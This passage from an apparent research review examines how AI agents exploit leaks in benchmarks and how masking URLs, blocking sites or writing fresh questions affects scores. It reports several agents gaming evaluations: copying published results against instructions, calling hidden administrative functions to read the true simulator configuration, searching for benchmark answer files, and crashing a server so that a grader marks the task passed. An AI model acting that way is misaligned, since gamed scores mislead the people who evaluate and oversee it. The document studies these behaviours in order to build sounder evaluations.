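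Copying published results might not have worked in some AutoExperiment tasks. Kim and colleagues shortened some experiments to save time, for example by training for fewer steps, and graded agents against the results of the shortened versions. Those results probably differ from the published ones, so an agent that submitted a published number could fail.

Designers could use this deliberately to detect copying. In the river task, they might leave 2018 out of the training data. If the correct error is then 8.3 cm, the grader will reject the published 7.4, and an agent that submits exactly 7.4 has probably copied it. This works even if the agent gets the number from the web or from memory, which masking the paper can't prevent.

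### Why a visible answer differs from a hint

A large gain from a visible answer is stronger evidence of exploitation than the same gain from a hint. An agent given the hint about the delay between gauges still has to write the code, train the model and measure the error.

An agent that does the task as intended doesn't need to know that the result is 7.4, so it should get about the same score whether or not the number is visible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score more than doubled when results were visible. Copying is the most likely explanation, especially as the researchers also saw agents copying values.

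A more innocent possibility is that the agent uses the answer to check its work. If it computes 18.8 cm and the paper reports 7.4 cm, it might look for a mistake and find that it treated centimetres as inches. Human researchers do this when they replicate a paper. The *ReplicationBench* prompt forbids this by telling agents not to refer to the stated results, but an agent that finds and fixes its own mistake has shown more ability than one that copies the answer.

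To distinguish copying the visible answer from using it to check work, researchers could replace it with a plausible wrong one. An agent that copies would submit the wrong number. An agent that checks its work might waste time looking for a mistake, but it could still submit the number it computed. The test could also reveal whether an agent keeps adjusting its code until it gets the wrong number.

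The scenario names in *CausalGame* reveal more than a hint but less than a full answer. An agent that reads "antenna_trap" still has to choose values for the components and can test them honestly. But the benchmark is supposed to measure whether agents can discover the misleading pattern for themselves, and the name reveals much of that pattern.

### What the agent intended

Even a clear case of copying doesn't show what the agent intended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet copied the paper's values despite explicit instructions not to use them. It may have disregarded the instructions when its own attempts failed, or lost track of them during a long run. Both would produce the same score, so researchers would need other evidence, such as transcripts, to tell them apart.

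In *CausalGame*, reading the scenario's name wasn't obviously against the rules. The published prompt calls the simulation a "black box" whose rules agents must discover by observation and experiment, but it includes no instruction to ignore information in the simulator's replies. The agents got the name from an ordinary request that they had good reason to make.

DeepSeek V4 Pro went further when Chen and colleagues ran it in a harness with a shell. It listed all the simulator's functions and called administrative ones that returned the true configuration. In some runs, it also tried to reset the game after a failed final submission. These actions are much harder to explain as an accident, although the agent could call these functions only because the designers had left them accessible.

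Chen and colleagues conclude that, given the chance, agents look for a shortcut instead of doing the experiment. The administrative calls support this for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but an agent that noticed a name in a reply may not have been looking for a shortcut. In both cases, the leak undermines the score as a measure of causal reasoning.

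## Experiments that mask URLs in the prompt

No published experiment appears to have run the same research tasks both with and without masking the links to the repository, paper or dataset. *ReplicationBench* masks numbers, not links. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) give agents either the whole paper or only the abstract and ask them to rebuild biological AI tools, without internet access in either case. The measured evidence on URLs comes from fraud detection and web search, so it applies only indirectly to research tasks.

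### The nearest research experiment

In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) removed the study's title, authors and DOI, which agents can normally see in CORE-Bench tasks. A DOI is a permanent identifier that also works as a web address. In CORE-Bench, an agent receives the code and data of a published study and answers questions about the output. The researchers ran the 54 tasks from 28 social science papers three times with the identifying details and three times without.

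| Agent | Correct, details shown | Correct, details removed | Failed to run, shown → removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 100% | 88.9% | 0% → 1.2% |
| Codex (GPT-5.3-Codex) | 100% | 76.5% | 0% → 16.7% |

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the visible details let agents retrieve answers instead of reproducing them. Both agents' perfect scores are suspicious, but the researchers switched off web search in their main experiment. If they did so here too, the agents couldn't have looked up a DOI and would have had to remember the results. That is possible, since CORE-Bench dates from 2024 and Claude Code's training data run to April 2025.

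Codex lost 38 of its 162 attempts when the identifying details were removed. In 27 of those, the code didn't finish or didn't produce the expected output, which suggests another explanation, since knowing a paper's title doesn't obviously help an agent install a missing package. Codex may have been using remembered answers to make up for broken code, or the anonymising edits may have broken something, such as a file path that contained an author's name.

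Researchers could separate these explanations by restoring the title, authors and DOI to the prompt while keeping the anonymised files. If the scores returned to 100%, removing that information had lowered them. If they stayed low, the edits had probably damaged the files. Restoring only the DOI would then measure the effect of the address.

### Ways to mask an address

Researchers can mask a URL in several ways, and the agent can get around each one differently. Here are four ways to treat the code link in the river task, code.example/hollin-lab/upstream-gauges.

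| Mask | What the agent sees | What it can still exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing | The paper's title and authors, as search terms |
| Placeholder | [LINK 1] | The fact that a page exists, and anything the page reveals when opened |
| Domain only | code.example | The site's reputation, and a place to search |
| Page title | "Upstream gauges: forecasting code" | A precise search query |

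Deleting the URL removes the most information, but the prompt still mentions "the released code", so the agent still has a hint that there is code to find. A working placeholder lets the agent open the repository without searching for it, though the README may include the repository's real URL.

Keeping only a URL's domain hides the laboratory and the topic, but it can still show where something was published, and models react to that too. According to *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), models favour computational linguistics papers labelled as coming from ACL, a language-processing conference, over ones labelled CVPR, a computer-vision conference. The preference reverses for computer-vision papers. The comparisons control for the papers' content, so the label itself has an effect. If the river task linked to a well-known journal's site, an agent might check the paper's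 claims less carefully.

*Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) tests this kind of cue in three steps. Agents choose from the same search results, first with all explicit source information hidden, then with the URLs restored, and finally with the source names in the text restored too. Revealing the URLs and names widened the gap between the sources that agents favoured and those they didn't. These steps are worth copying in a research benchmark because masking a URL achieves little if the text still names the laboratory.

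Replacing a URL with the page's title may be the weakest mask, since people find pages by typing titles into search engines. An agent may not even need a title. Masking links in the prompt wouldn't have prevented either of two leaks that *Glasseek* (2026) describes. In one run, a search agent guessed which benchmark its question came from, expected the answers to be available, and found the raw data file. In another, it opened a research paper that discussed the same question and read "Ground-truth answer: Copper".

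### Addresses as evidence of fraud

In *FraudSMSWalker*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2026) masked URLs because they suspected that agents judge a website by its reputation and neglect what it asks people to do. Their benchmark has 699 cases, 332 fraudulent and 367 benign. Each case pairs a text message, such as a notice about a delayed parcel, with the page it links to. The agent must decide whether the message and page together amount to fraud. Many of the benign pages contain login forms or payment requests, which also appear in scams.

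The researchers tested the effect of visible URLs by giving one model, Qwen3.6-Plus, fixed local copies of the pages. The model either inspected a page with browser tools or received its contents as text, and in each setting the URL was either visible or masked. Recall below is the percentage of cases in a class that the model labelled correctly.

| Setting | Fraud recall | Benign recall | Mean of the two | Accuracy |
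|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, URLs shown | 75.90% | 26.16% | 51.0% | 49.8% |
| Agent, URLs masked | 29.82% | 83.11% | 56.5% | 57.8% |
| Text only, URLs shown | 46.99% | 56.95% | 52.0% | 52.2% |
| Text only, URLs masked | 35.84% | 76.57% | 56.2% | 57.2% |

The agent's fraud recall was much higher with URLs, but it was calling most cases fraud. It flagged 252 of the 332 fraudulent cases (76%) and 271 of the 367 benign ones (74%). Its mean recall across the two classes was 51%, barely above the 50% expected from always answering "fraud" or tossing a coin, neither of which uses the evidence.

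Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgments, has separate measures for these two aspects of performance. Let $H$ be the share of fraudulent cases that the agent flags, and $F$ the share of benign cases that it flags. The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(z(H) + z(F)\right)$$

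$d'$ measures how well the agent separates fraud from legitimate business, and $c$ is its threshold for calling fraud, which is negative when the agent calls fraud readily. Based on the published recalls, $c$ was $-0.67$ with URLs and $0.74$ without them, so the agent went from favoring fraud verdicts to favoring benign ones. Its $d'$ rose from 0.06 with URLs to 0.43 without them, which is still poor, but without URLs the agent flagged fraudulent cases noticeably more often than benign ones.

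The improvement in discrimination is less certain than the change in threshold. Masking raised the agent's mean recall by 5.4 points, with a rough 95% interval of 1 to 10 points if the two conditions are treated as independent samples. In the text-only setting, the interval runs from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 9. The agent's two recalls changed by 46 and 57 points, far more than sampling noise would explain, but those changes come from only one model.

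Zhou and colleagues report that the agent often treated unofficial domains and bare IP addresses as signs of fraud, which produced many false alarms on benign cases. The URLs therefore weren't a shortcut to the right answer in this test. This result depends partly on how they chose the pages, since they deliberately looked for benign ones that resemble scams. They acknowledge that addresses are useful to real fraud filters, and an official domain might well be good evidence in an ordinary sample of text messages.

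The test also shows why it helps to vary the tools and the mask together. Showing URLs raised fraud recall by 46 points when the model had a browser but by only 11 when it didn't. With URLs masked, the browser made almost no difference to accuracy. Perhaps the agent gave the URL more weight because it saw the URL again while browsing, but checking that would take another experiment.

### What masking left in place

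Masking URLs did not by itself make the model label most sites as benign. In the main evaluation, where Qwen3.6-Plus visited live pages with masked URLs, its fraud recall was 84.04% and its benign recall was 20.98%, close to its results on the local copies with URLs shown. Live pages sometimes redirect or fail to load, and Zhou and colleagues found that agents often took this as evidence of fraud. They warn against comparing the live and local scores directly, but the contrast suggests that the effect of masking depends heavily on the rest of the harness.

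The agents also kept making claims about addresses they couldn't see. The researchers had another model review the transcripts from the live pages, and it flagged unsupported reasoning, such as claims about official domains or a URL's credibility, in about 26% of cases for GPT-5.5 and between 42% and 55% for most of the other models. The placeholder in the text message may have encouraged these claims by showing the agent that there was an address to be suspicious about. Another condition could test this by deleting the link from the message.

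A mask may remove evidence that the agent needs. Two people reviewed a sample of 140 cases and found that 96% retained enough evidence apart from reputation. This check is useful, but the reviewers also had audit notes that the models never saw.

### Addresses as working tools

Agents also use URLs to open pages, and masking can interfere with that. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this interference in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, using the experiment mentioned earlier that replaces exact URLs with page titles. Their agents search a fixed collection of documents, open pages from the results, and look for text within them. The harness stores every page an agent finds, so the agent can reopen a page after its contents are no longer in view.

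The researchers compared the two versions on 100 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult web searches, and counted how often an attempt to open a page failed.

| Model | Exact URLs | Page titles |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 18.60% | 20.75% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.41% | 26.24% |

For the larger model, this means about 29% more failed attempts. Hiding old error messages had a smaller effect, raising its error rate to 24.56%. Zhang and colleagues explain that with exact URLs, the model doesn't have to reconstruct where a page is.

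The smaller model's increase of about 2 points could easily be noise. Both models are also small by current standards, so a frontier agent might handle titles without trouble. The error rate doesn't measure how many more answers were wrong because of the mask, since an agent that fails to open a page can try again. But if its steps are limited, repeated failures may leave it too few to finish the task.

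These extra errors are unrelated to leaks. If researchers replaced the links in a research benchmark with titles and the score fell, some of the drop could come from agents failing to open pages they were allowed to read. Short, neutral labels such as "page 3" avoid most of this problem if the harness converts them to the right address. Comparing scores under such labels with scores under titles would show how much the extra work of finding the page lowers the score.

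### Masking the addresses in the river task

Suppose researchers run the masked river prompt with neutral labels that work and with web search on.

If the score drops when the addresses are masked, the agent was using them in some way. It may have used the laboratory's name to find the published error of 7.4 cm, which would be a leak, or the "v2" in the data address to find the right documentation, which is legitimate. It may also have had trouble passing the labels to its download tool. The researchers can check for download problems by counting failed downloads in both conditions. They can test the version number by putting it back in the label, as in "river data, version 2", and seeing whether the score recovers.

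A rise would suggest that the addresses had been misleading the agent, which might, for example, have followed the laboratory's name to an older repository and copied settings that don't suit this dataset. A rise can also come from a leak if the designers have changed the training years so that copying 7.4 fails, because masking makes the paper harder to find and may lead the agent to do the work itself.

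The fraud experiment suggests that either change could also occur because the addresses affect how willing the agent is to answer. This matters if the benchmark includes impossible tasks, for which the correct response is to say so. Alizadeh and colleagues found a similar effect in their 221-task benchmark when they gave agents the original papers. Claude Code's overall accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.5%, but on the ten tasks with missing data or code it fell from 100% to 63.3%, because the agent tended to take the expected number from the paper.

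The published totals imply that Claude Code's accuracy on the other 211 tasks rose from about 93% to 96%. The mean of the two groups' accuracies therefore fell from about 97% to 80%, while the overall score rose slightly. A visible link to the paper could have the same effect on an agent with web access. Researchers who mask links should report possible and impossible tasks separately, as Zhou and colleagues do for fraudulent and benign cases.

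If masking the URL changed nothing in the river task, the result would be hard to interpret because the agent could still use the title to find the published paper. The URL may also have been left in a footnote or the README. The researchers can check this by searching everything the agent read for "hollin-lab".

Researchers would learn more if they also masked the title and authors' names, in the prompt and on the first page of the PDF, and removed the URL from the downloaded files. If the difference in scores then passed an equivalence test, they could reasonably say that this agent's average score didn't depend much on those details. The agent might still recognise the study from its method or remember the result.

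## Experiments that block web pages or replace the questions

Even when every address is masked, an agent can often find a leak by searching for the question's wording. In one run from *Glasseek*, the agent suspected that its question came from a benchmark and searched for the exact text, and the results included a dataset record with both the question and the answer. This is search-time contamination, in which an agent finds benchmark questions or answers on the web during the test.

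Researchers can either restrict which web pages the agent can open or write new questions. Each design still leaves the agent some ways to reach the answer. In the table, "memory" means what the model learned in training.

| Design | What it rules out | What can still give the answer away |
|---|---|---|
| Block a list of sites | Copies on those sites | Copies on other sites, or memory |
| Discard any page that contains the question | Word-for-word copies on any site | Reworded copies, or memory |
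| Replace the web with a fixed document collection | All live pages | A leak that the researchers collected by mistake, or memory |
| Ask about recent facts | Answers that the model learned before those facts existed | Copies of the new benchmark, once somebody posts them |

### Blocking Hugging Face

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) was the first study of the problem under this name. The researchers, who work at the model evaluation company Scale AI, tested three of Perplexity's search agents on three benchmarks. These were Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has 2,500 difficult questions written by experts; SimpleQA, which has 4,326 short factual questions; and GPQA, which has 448 graduate-level science questions that each agent answered four times. The researchers counted an answer as contaminated if the agent had retrieved a Hugging Face address containing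 the benchmark's name.

| Benchmark | Sonar Pro | Sonar Reasoning Pro | Sonar Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 3.4% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| SimpleQA | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| GPQA | 2.3% | 1.9% | 4.2% |

The "approximately 3%" in the paper's abstract therefore fits HLE best. For HLE, the detector flags any Hugging Face address that contains the letters "hle", so it would also flag a dataset with "athletes" in its address. It misses copies of the benchmark under other names and all copies on other sites.

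The rates also depend on the search tool. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face address, perhaps because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. These tests date from mid-2025, so current agents may behave differently.

Users had to request access to the HLE and GPQA datasets on Hugging Face, a restriction meant to prevent such leaks. But people had posted open copies, and some had removed the canary string, a marker that helps model developers keep a benchmark out of their training data.

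On HLE, the agents were more accurate on contaminated questions than on the rest, by over 10 points for Sonar Pro and 20 for Sonar Deep Research. On SimpleQA, Sonar Pro and Sonar Reasoning Pro answered every contaminated question correctly. That was about 7 points better than on the other questions, but each agent had only about 50 contaminated questions, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. On GPQA, the agents were no more accurate on contaminated questions than on the rest.

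These comparisons involve different questions, and the contaminated ones may have been easier or harder than average. Han and colleagues therefore blocked Hugging Face and reran the contaminated questions. Accuracy on them fell by "approximately 15%".

They never state whether this drop is in percentage points or relative to the original accuracy. If accuracy had been 50%, a drop of 15 points would leave 35%, while a relative drop of 15% would leave 42.5%. Their chart shows an "accuracy difference" between the two conditions, so they probably mean percentage points. Only that chart gives the separate drops for each agent and benchmark.

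The rerun revealed an effect on GPQA that didn't appear in the first comparison. Sonar Deep Research did worse on the contaminated questions once it couldn't use Hugging Face, even though with access it had done no better on them than on the others. Those questions may have been harder than average, and the leak may only have offset that difficulty.

The experiment doesn't include a rerun of the same questions without the block. The contaminated questions are those where the agent happened to reach Hugging Face in the first run, which is then compared with a new, blocked run. An unblocked rerun would show how often the agent finds the site again and how much accuracy changes by chance. It would also help to block another large site that hosts no benchmark answers, as a placebo.

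### Why the whole score barely moves

A large effect on a few questions almost disappears in the average. If a share $q$ of the questions is contaminated and blocking lowers accuracy on them by $d$ points, the whole score changes by

$$\Delta S = q \times d$$

With $q = 0.03$ and $d = 15$, the score falls by 0.45 points. Sonar Pro had 84 contaminated HLE questions, so a 15-point drop in accuracy on those questions would mean about 13 fewer correct answers on the 2,500-question benchmark.

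Such a change is too small to detect in the total score. Suppose the researchers run each question once per condition, with the run-to-run variance of 0.10 assumed in the earlier power calculation, and ignore variation in the effect between questions. The standard error is then about 0.9 points for all 2,500 questions, twice the size of the effect. For the 84 contaminated questions it is about 4.9 points, and a 15-point drop is three times that. Researchers who want to detect contamination at this rate therefore have to identify the contaminated questions first, and their result depends on how accurately they do so.

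Han and colleagues argue that even 3% can matter on HLE, where OpenAI's o3 beat o4-mini by only 2.2%. But a half-point gain wouldn't reverse that ranking, even if only o3 had benefited. To reverse it, contamination would have to be more common than their detector found or have a larger effect per question.

To look for other sources, they ran the full benchmarks with different search settings. Besides the default and the Hugging Face block, they tried turning search off, searching only Hugging Face, and searching only pages dated before the benchmark's release. Search roughly tripled Sonar Deep Research's score on HLE and more than doubled it on SimpleQA. Blocking Hugging Face undid only a small part of these gains. GPQA scores hardly changed under any setting, so the models could apparently answer most of those questions without the web.

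The date limit lowered scores on HLE and SimpleQA, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research on HLE, but scores stayed well above those without search. Pages published after the benchmarks came out had therefore probably helped. Some of those pages may have been copies or discussions of the questions, and others may have been new, legitimate sources. Perplexity's filter also relies on the date in a page's metadata, which can be missing. The date limit is therefore a useful warning sign, but it doesn't show how much of the drop came from leaks.

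### From a suspicious address to a leaked answer

A Hugging Face address can appear in an agent's search results without the agent seeing an answer. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of exposure and uses a separate detector for each.

- Benchmark metadata leakage means that the search results include an address associated with benchmarks or exams. The detector matches addresses against a list of sites, benchmark names and words such as "quiz" and "test".
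- Question-context leakage means that the agent retrieved text from the question, or from its source, without the answer. The detector finds the longest stretch of text shared by the page and the question, then divides its length by the question's length.
- Explicit answer leakage means that the page has both the question and its correct answer. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reads the page and must find long word-for-word passages of the question with the answer attached.

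The first detector is very broad and might flag an ordinary page about a blood test. The third is much stricter. On the MedQA benchmark, human reviewers confirmed about 95% of the answer leaks it flagged. On the Medbullets benchmark, they confirmed all of them and found that it caught 83% of the real leaks. That 83% is based on very few cases, because the detector flagged only ten steps in all of Medbullets.

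The researchers ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent from Alibaba, on six sets of medical and scientific questions. The leak rates below combine all questions for which the third detector found an answer.

| Benchmark | Questions | Answer leaked | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
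| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| HLE, biology and chemistry | 149 | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |

Search raised scores on MedXpertQA by 12 points, although the detector found leaked answers for fewer than 1% of its questions. Unless the detector missed many leaks, most of that gain came from something else, probably ordinary research.

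Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination can inflate performance by "up to 4%", but they don't show the calculation. The figure matches the difference between the agent's score on all the HLE questions (24.8%) and its score on those for which no suspicious address appeared (20.8%). Leaked answers can't explain all of this difference, because the detector found them for only three of the 149 questions, so they could have raised the score by at most 2 points.

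The comparison also assumes that questions with and without suspicious addresses are equally difficult, which seems unlikely. On MedMCQA, the agent was right 90% of the time when it saw no suspicious address, 84% when it saw only a suspicious address, and 62% when it found question text but no answer. Seeing the question again shouldn't make it much harder. The agent more likely kept searching on hard questions and so came across more copies of them.

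The effect on MedMCQA may be larger than 4 points. The agent got about 95% of the leaked questions right and 85% of the rest. If it would have scored 85% on the leaked questions without the leaks, they added about 2.5 points to its overall score. If it would have scored only 72.5%, as it did without search, they added about 5.

Measuring changes within a run avoids the problem of comparing different questions. After a step that exposed an answer, the share of correct provisional answers rose from 8% to 90% on MedQA and from 19% to 79% on MedMCQA. Wang and colleagues counted a step with no answer as wrong, so the starting figures are somewhat too low, but the increase is hard to explain without the leak. By contrast, accuracy fell on all six benchmarks after the agent merely saw a suspicious address.

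They also used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until an event occurs. Here the event was the agent's first correct answer. On the six benchmarks, seeing a leaked answer multiplied the rate of first correct answers at each step by 2.2 to 8.9. For suspicious addresses, the multiplier was below 1 on five of the six.

Even frequent exposure may barely change the score if the model already knows the material. On the first 100 MedQA questions, Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing the question and answer for 60. It scored 99% with search and 97% without. Search could add at most 3 points, so the effect was small even though most questions were affected. Dilution, by contrast, hides a large effect because few questions are affected.

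Another agent, Valyu, seems to draw on curated sources and had no leaks on those 100 questions. The researchers then gave it 100 questions from PubMedQA, a benchmark built from medical abstracts in PubMed, which Valyu searches. They report leakage of 78% in one place and 65 questions in another. PubMedQA normally gives the model the abstract as part of the task, so whether retrieving it counts as a leak depends on how the agent was meant to find the answer. Either way, restricting a search tool doesn't help if it still covers the source of the questions.

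Wang and colleagues didn't rerun any questions with the leaking pages blocked. Their detectors show what the agents saw in more detail than Han and colleagues' address check does, but give weaker evidence of how the agents would have done without those pages.

### Blocking searches as well as pages

The rules in *Glasseek* cover more of the agent's tools. The harness blocks pages from known benchmark hosts, including Hugging Face datasets and GitHub repositories, and any address that contains a benchmark's name. It applies the same rules to search queries and results. It also restricts access to local files, in case the answers are stored there.

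To measure leakage, the researchers searched each run's record for requests that targeted benchmark sites or names. A language model then checked whether the returned text closely matched the question. A run counted as leaked only if both checks were positive. The researchers compared five openly available models with and without the defences.

| Model | Leaked runs | Accuracy on those questions, off → on | Whole benchmark, off → on |
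|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% → 46.5% | 63.4% → 58.3% |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% → 62.2% | 68.6% → 65.9% |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% → 75.4% | 70.2% → 69.6% |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% → 76.2% | 64.2% → 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% → 51.9% | 71.3% → 70.8% |

The percentages are consistent with BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions that require long web searches. If that is the benchmark used, Apodex-mini lost only two correct answers on its leaked questions, which could easily be chance, while Agents-A1 lost more than 60.

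Models that find leaks more often don't necessarily gain more from them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found leaks less often than Apodex-mini but lost five times as many points on those questions when the defences were on. All five models still answered between 46% and 76% of the affected questions correctly, so they could reach many of the leaked answers another way. For example, the agent that searched for its exact question had found the same dates in independent sources before it saw the dataset record.

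The dilution formula reproduces the last column almost exactly. For Agents-A1, 11.2% of 45.1 points is 5.1 points, and for the other models the formula is within 0.2 points. This match is closer than expected from two separate runs of the whole benchmark, where chance would typically shift the difference by a point or so. The researchers may have rerun only the leaked questions and kept the other results. If so, the experiment can't show whether the blocks also made legitimate searches harder, for example by removing a GitHub page that an agent needed.

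Any list of blocked sites will also be incomplete. The leaks included old evaluation logs on Hugging Face and another agent's complete search record on GitHub. Han's and Wang's teams both recommend publishing such records so that others can check for contamination, but the published records can also leak answers.

The harness in *Search2Skill* (2026), a paper on training search agents, excludes sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub and also discards any fetched page that contains the original question. The second check could catch a copy on a blog that isn't blocked, but it would probably miss a paraphrase or a table that lists only question numbers and answers. A harness whose search results include excerpts would have to check those too, since an excerpt can reveal the answer before the agent opens a page.

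### A fixed collection of documents

Researchers can also choose which pages to include, rather than which live pages to exclude. Chen, Ma and colleagues did this for 830 of the BrowseComp questions in *BrowseComp-Plus*. Agents search a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, so every agent has the same sources and nobody can add leaked answers between tests.

To build the collection, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked for pages that supported every clue. Fourteen students spent over 400 hours checking the evidence and looking for replacements where it fell short. To add distractors, which are pages that look relevant but don't help, the researchers had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries and collected the pages that Google returned. On average, each question has about six evidence documents and 76 distractors.

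The students checked the evidence documents, but the distractors came from automatic searches and might include a leaked answer. Because the collection is fixed, researchers can search it for leaks once and delete any they find. The selection of questions may matter more than leaks. The team dropped questions when o3 couldn't supply evidence, when a page wouldn't download, or when the students couldn't complete the evidence, so the remaining 830 are probably somewhat easier to research than the original 1,266.

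The choice of search tool also has a large effect. On the same documents, GPT-5 scored 55.9% with BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, and 70.1% with a model that matches passages by meaning. This 14-point difference is larger than any whole-benchmark contamination effect described above. With Google's live search, GPT-5 scored 59.9%. A lower score on a fixed collection than on the live web is therefore poor evidence of contamination unless the search tool works equally well in both.

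### Answers from memory

None of these blocks can prevent a model from answering from memory. In a test without tools, *Glasseek* found that GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of BrowseComp questions this way, while open models built on the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B averaged 1.5%. GPT-5.5 may know enough about the world to guess who or what a question describes, without having seen the benchmark itself.

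*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines how such knowledge affects search. In closed-book tests, six models answered between 20% and 45% of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. The researchers then removed every document that supported the right answer from the BrowseComp-Plus collection and let the models search the rest. Although the models could still have answered from memory, the average fell from 26.1% closed-book to 6.2%, and the best closed-book model, MiniMax M2.5, fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

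The researchers conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses, and struggle to make progress when they find no confirmation. Consistent with this, more than half of the agents' queries used information that had first appeared in their own reasoning. But a sensible person would also search by forming a guess and then checking it.

The instructions may also explain part of the drop. The closed-book prompt included an instruction to "make your best educated guess" when uncertain, while the default search prompt included instructions to "avoid unsupported speculation" and cross-check sources. A model that followed both prompts would give a remembered answer in the closed-book test but might withhold it in the search test. Using the same instruction about guessing in both tests would remove this difference.

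### Questions about the previous 90 days

To reduce the role of memory, *LiveBrowseComp* uses 335 new questions that depend on facts from the 90 days before the benchmark was built. The questions draw on databases of news, films, games, sports, earthquakes and software vulnerabilities, and leave out widely reported events. One question asks for the title of an eight-minute film from March 2026, given its themes and the origins of its production companies' names.

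Reviewers checked that each question needed recent information by looking for older pages that could replace the recent ones. Three other people tried to solve each question, and the researchers dropped it if any of them succeeded within 30 minutes. The researchers also had four models generate candidate answers so that reviewers could look for a second answer that fitted all the clues.

Without tools, every model scored below 2%. This is good evidence that the models couldn't recall complete answers, but they could still use memory for part of the work, because a question needs only one recent clue. In one example, the agent has to combine a 2026 software vulnerability with an older one and give the year of the older one. A model that already knows about the older vulnerability has less to look up.

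With search, the 11 models scored an average of about 29 points lower than on BrowseComp. The drops ranged from 13.8 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for Seed 2.0, although the abstract gives a range of 25 to 40.

The ranking of models also changed somewhat. BrowseComp's rank correlation was 0.87 with its Chinese-language counterpart and 0.74 with LiveBrowseComp. The researchers conclude that scores on older benchmarks no longer reliably predict performance. But with 11 models, the difference between these correlations could be due to chance, and the same three models lead both BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp.

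Fresh questions don't prevent search-time contamination for long. LiveBrowseComp is on Hugging Face, so an agent with open web access might now find it. Models trained after early 2026 may also have learned the facts its questions test. Anyone who uses the benchmark later needs to block copies of it and repeat the closed-book test.

### Did lost memory cause the drop?

*LiveBrowseComp* attributes the lower scores to models no longer being able to rely on memory, because people found the two benchmarks about equally hard. The people tested were annotators who hadn't written any of the questions and had to work for at least two hours before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp ones, in similar amounts of time.

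The researchers don't state in the text how many questions the annotators tried. If they tried 50 from each benchmark, the 95% interval for the difference would be about 18 points either way. That would still exclude a drop of 29 points, the average for the models, so the new questions are probably not drastically harder for people.

They could still be harder for agents. All the models used one search service, which may cover obscure pages from the last few weeks less well than older ones, and the researchers acknowledge that this could affect the results. A person can try another search engine or open a page that the agent's reading tool can't handle. The harness also affects scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 38.3% on LiveBrowseComp in the original tests and 48.1% in the *Glasseek* harness.

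The closed-book results show that direct recall isn't enough to account for the drop. If the models lost points only because they could no longer recall answers, the drop shouldn't be larger than the share of BrowseComp questions they could answer from memory, but it was larger for five of the six models with both figures. GLM 5.1 answered 23.3% closed-book, even with four attempts per question, while its score with search fell by 34.1 points. The sixth model, MiniMax M2.5, could answer about twice as many questions from memory as the others, yet its drop of 32.4 points was similar to theirs. Memory could still explain the drop, because it can help without supplying a complete answer, for example by suggesting what to search for.

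Memory is a less likely explanation for the gap between one small model's scores. Glasseeker-9B, which the *Glasseek* team trained for web search, scored 61.6% on BrowseComp and 31.3% on LiveBrowseComp, a difference of 30 points. The 61.6% includes extra attempts when the agent ran out of steps, but its first attempts alone scored 54.5%, which would still leave a difference of 23 points. The team doesn't report the model's closed-book score, but it probably remembers very little, because it has only nine billion parameters and the larger Qwen-based models in the team's test answered just 1.5% of BrowseComp questions from memory. Yet its score seems to have dropped almost as much as those of the large models. This suggests that the new questions are harder for agents to research, at least with these tools, although the model's training may have suited BrowseComp particularly well.

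A more direct test would change only the age of the facts. The researchers could use the same databases, filters and annotators to write a second set of questions about events from several years earlier. If agents did much better on the older set and people didn't, lost memory would be a more convincing explanation, especially if the advantage were largest for models with high closed-book scores. The search service would also need to find the supporting pages equally well for both sets, which the researchers could check by searching for those pages directly.

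## What agents' transcripts add

A score shows how often an agent passed, not how it passed, so several of the papers above also looked at transcripts. *CausalGame* found its leak because agents repeated the hidden scenario names in their reports, and *Glasseek* counted leaks by searching the agents' requests and checking what came back.

Transcripts can also reveal exploits that no ablation would find, because there is no cue to remove. In one CVE-Bench task, the agent has to use a particular vulnerability to send a server into an endless loop. CAISI found that GPT-4o instead kept sending the server random data until it stopped responding, and the grader counted this as a success.

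### Filters, judges and human readers

The easiest way to check thousands of transcripts is to search them for keywords. In the river task, researchers might search for "7.4", the published error. This would flag an agent that opened the published paper, but also one that trained the model properly and got 7.4. It would miss an agent that read the number off an image of the results chart. Searching for "hollin-lab" would flag every run, because the address is in the prompt. A better filter would look for 7.4 only in pages and files that the agent opened before it had a result of its own.

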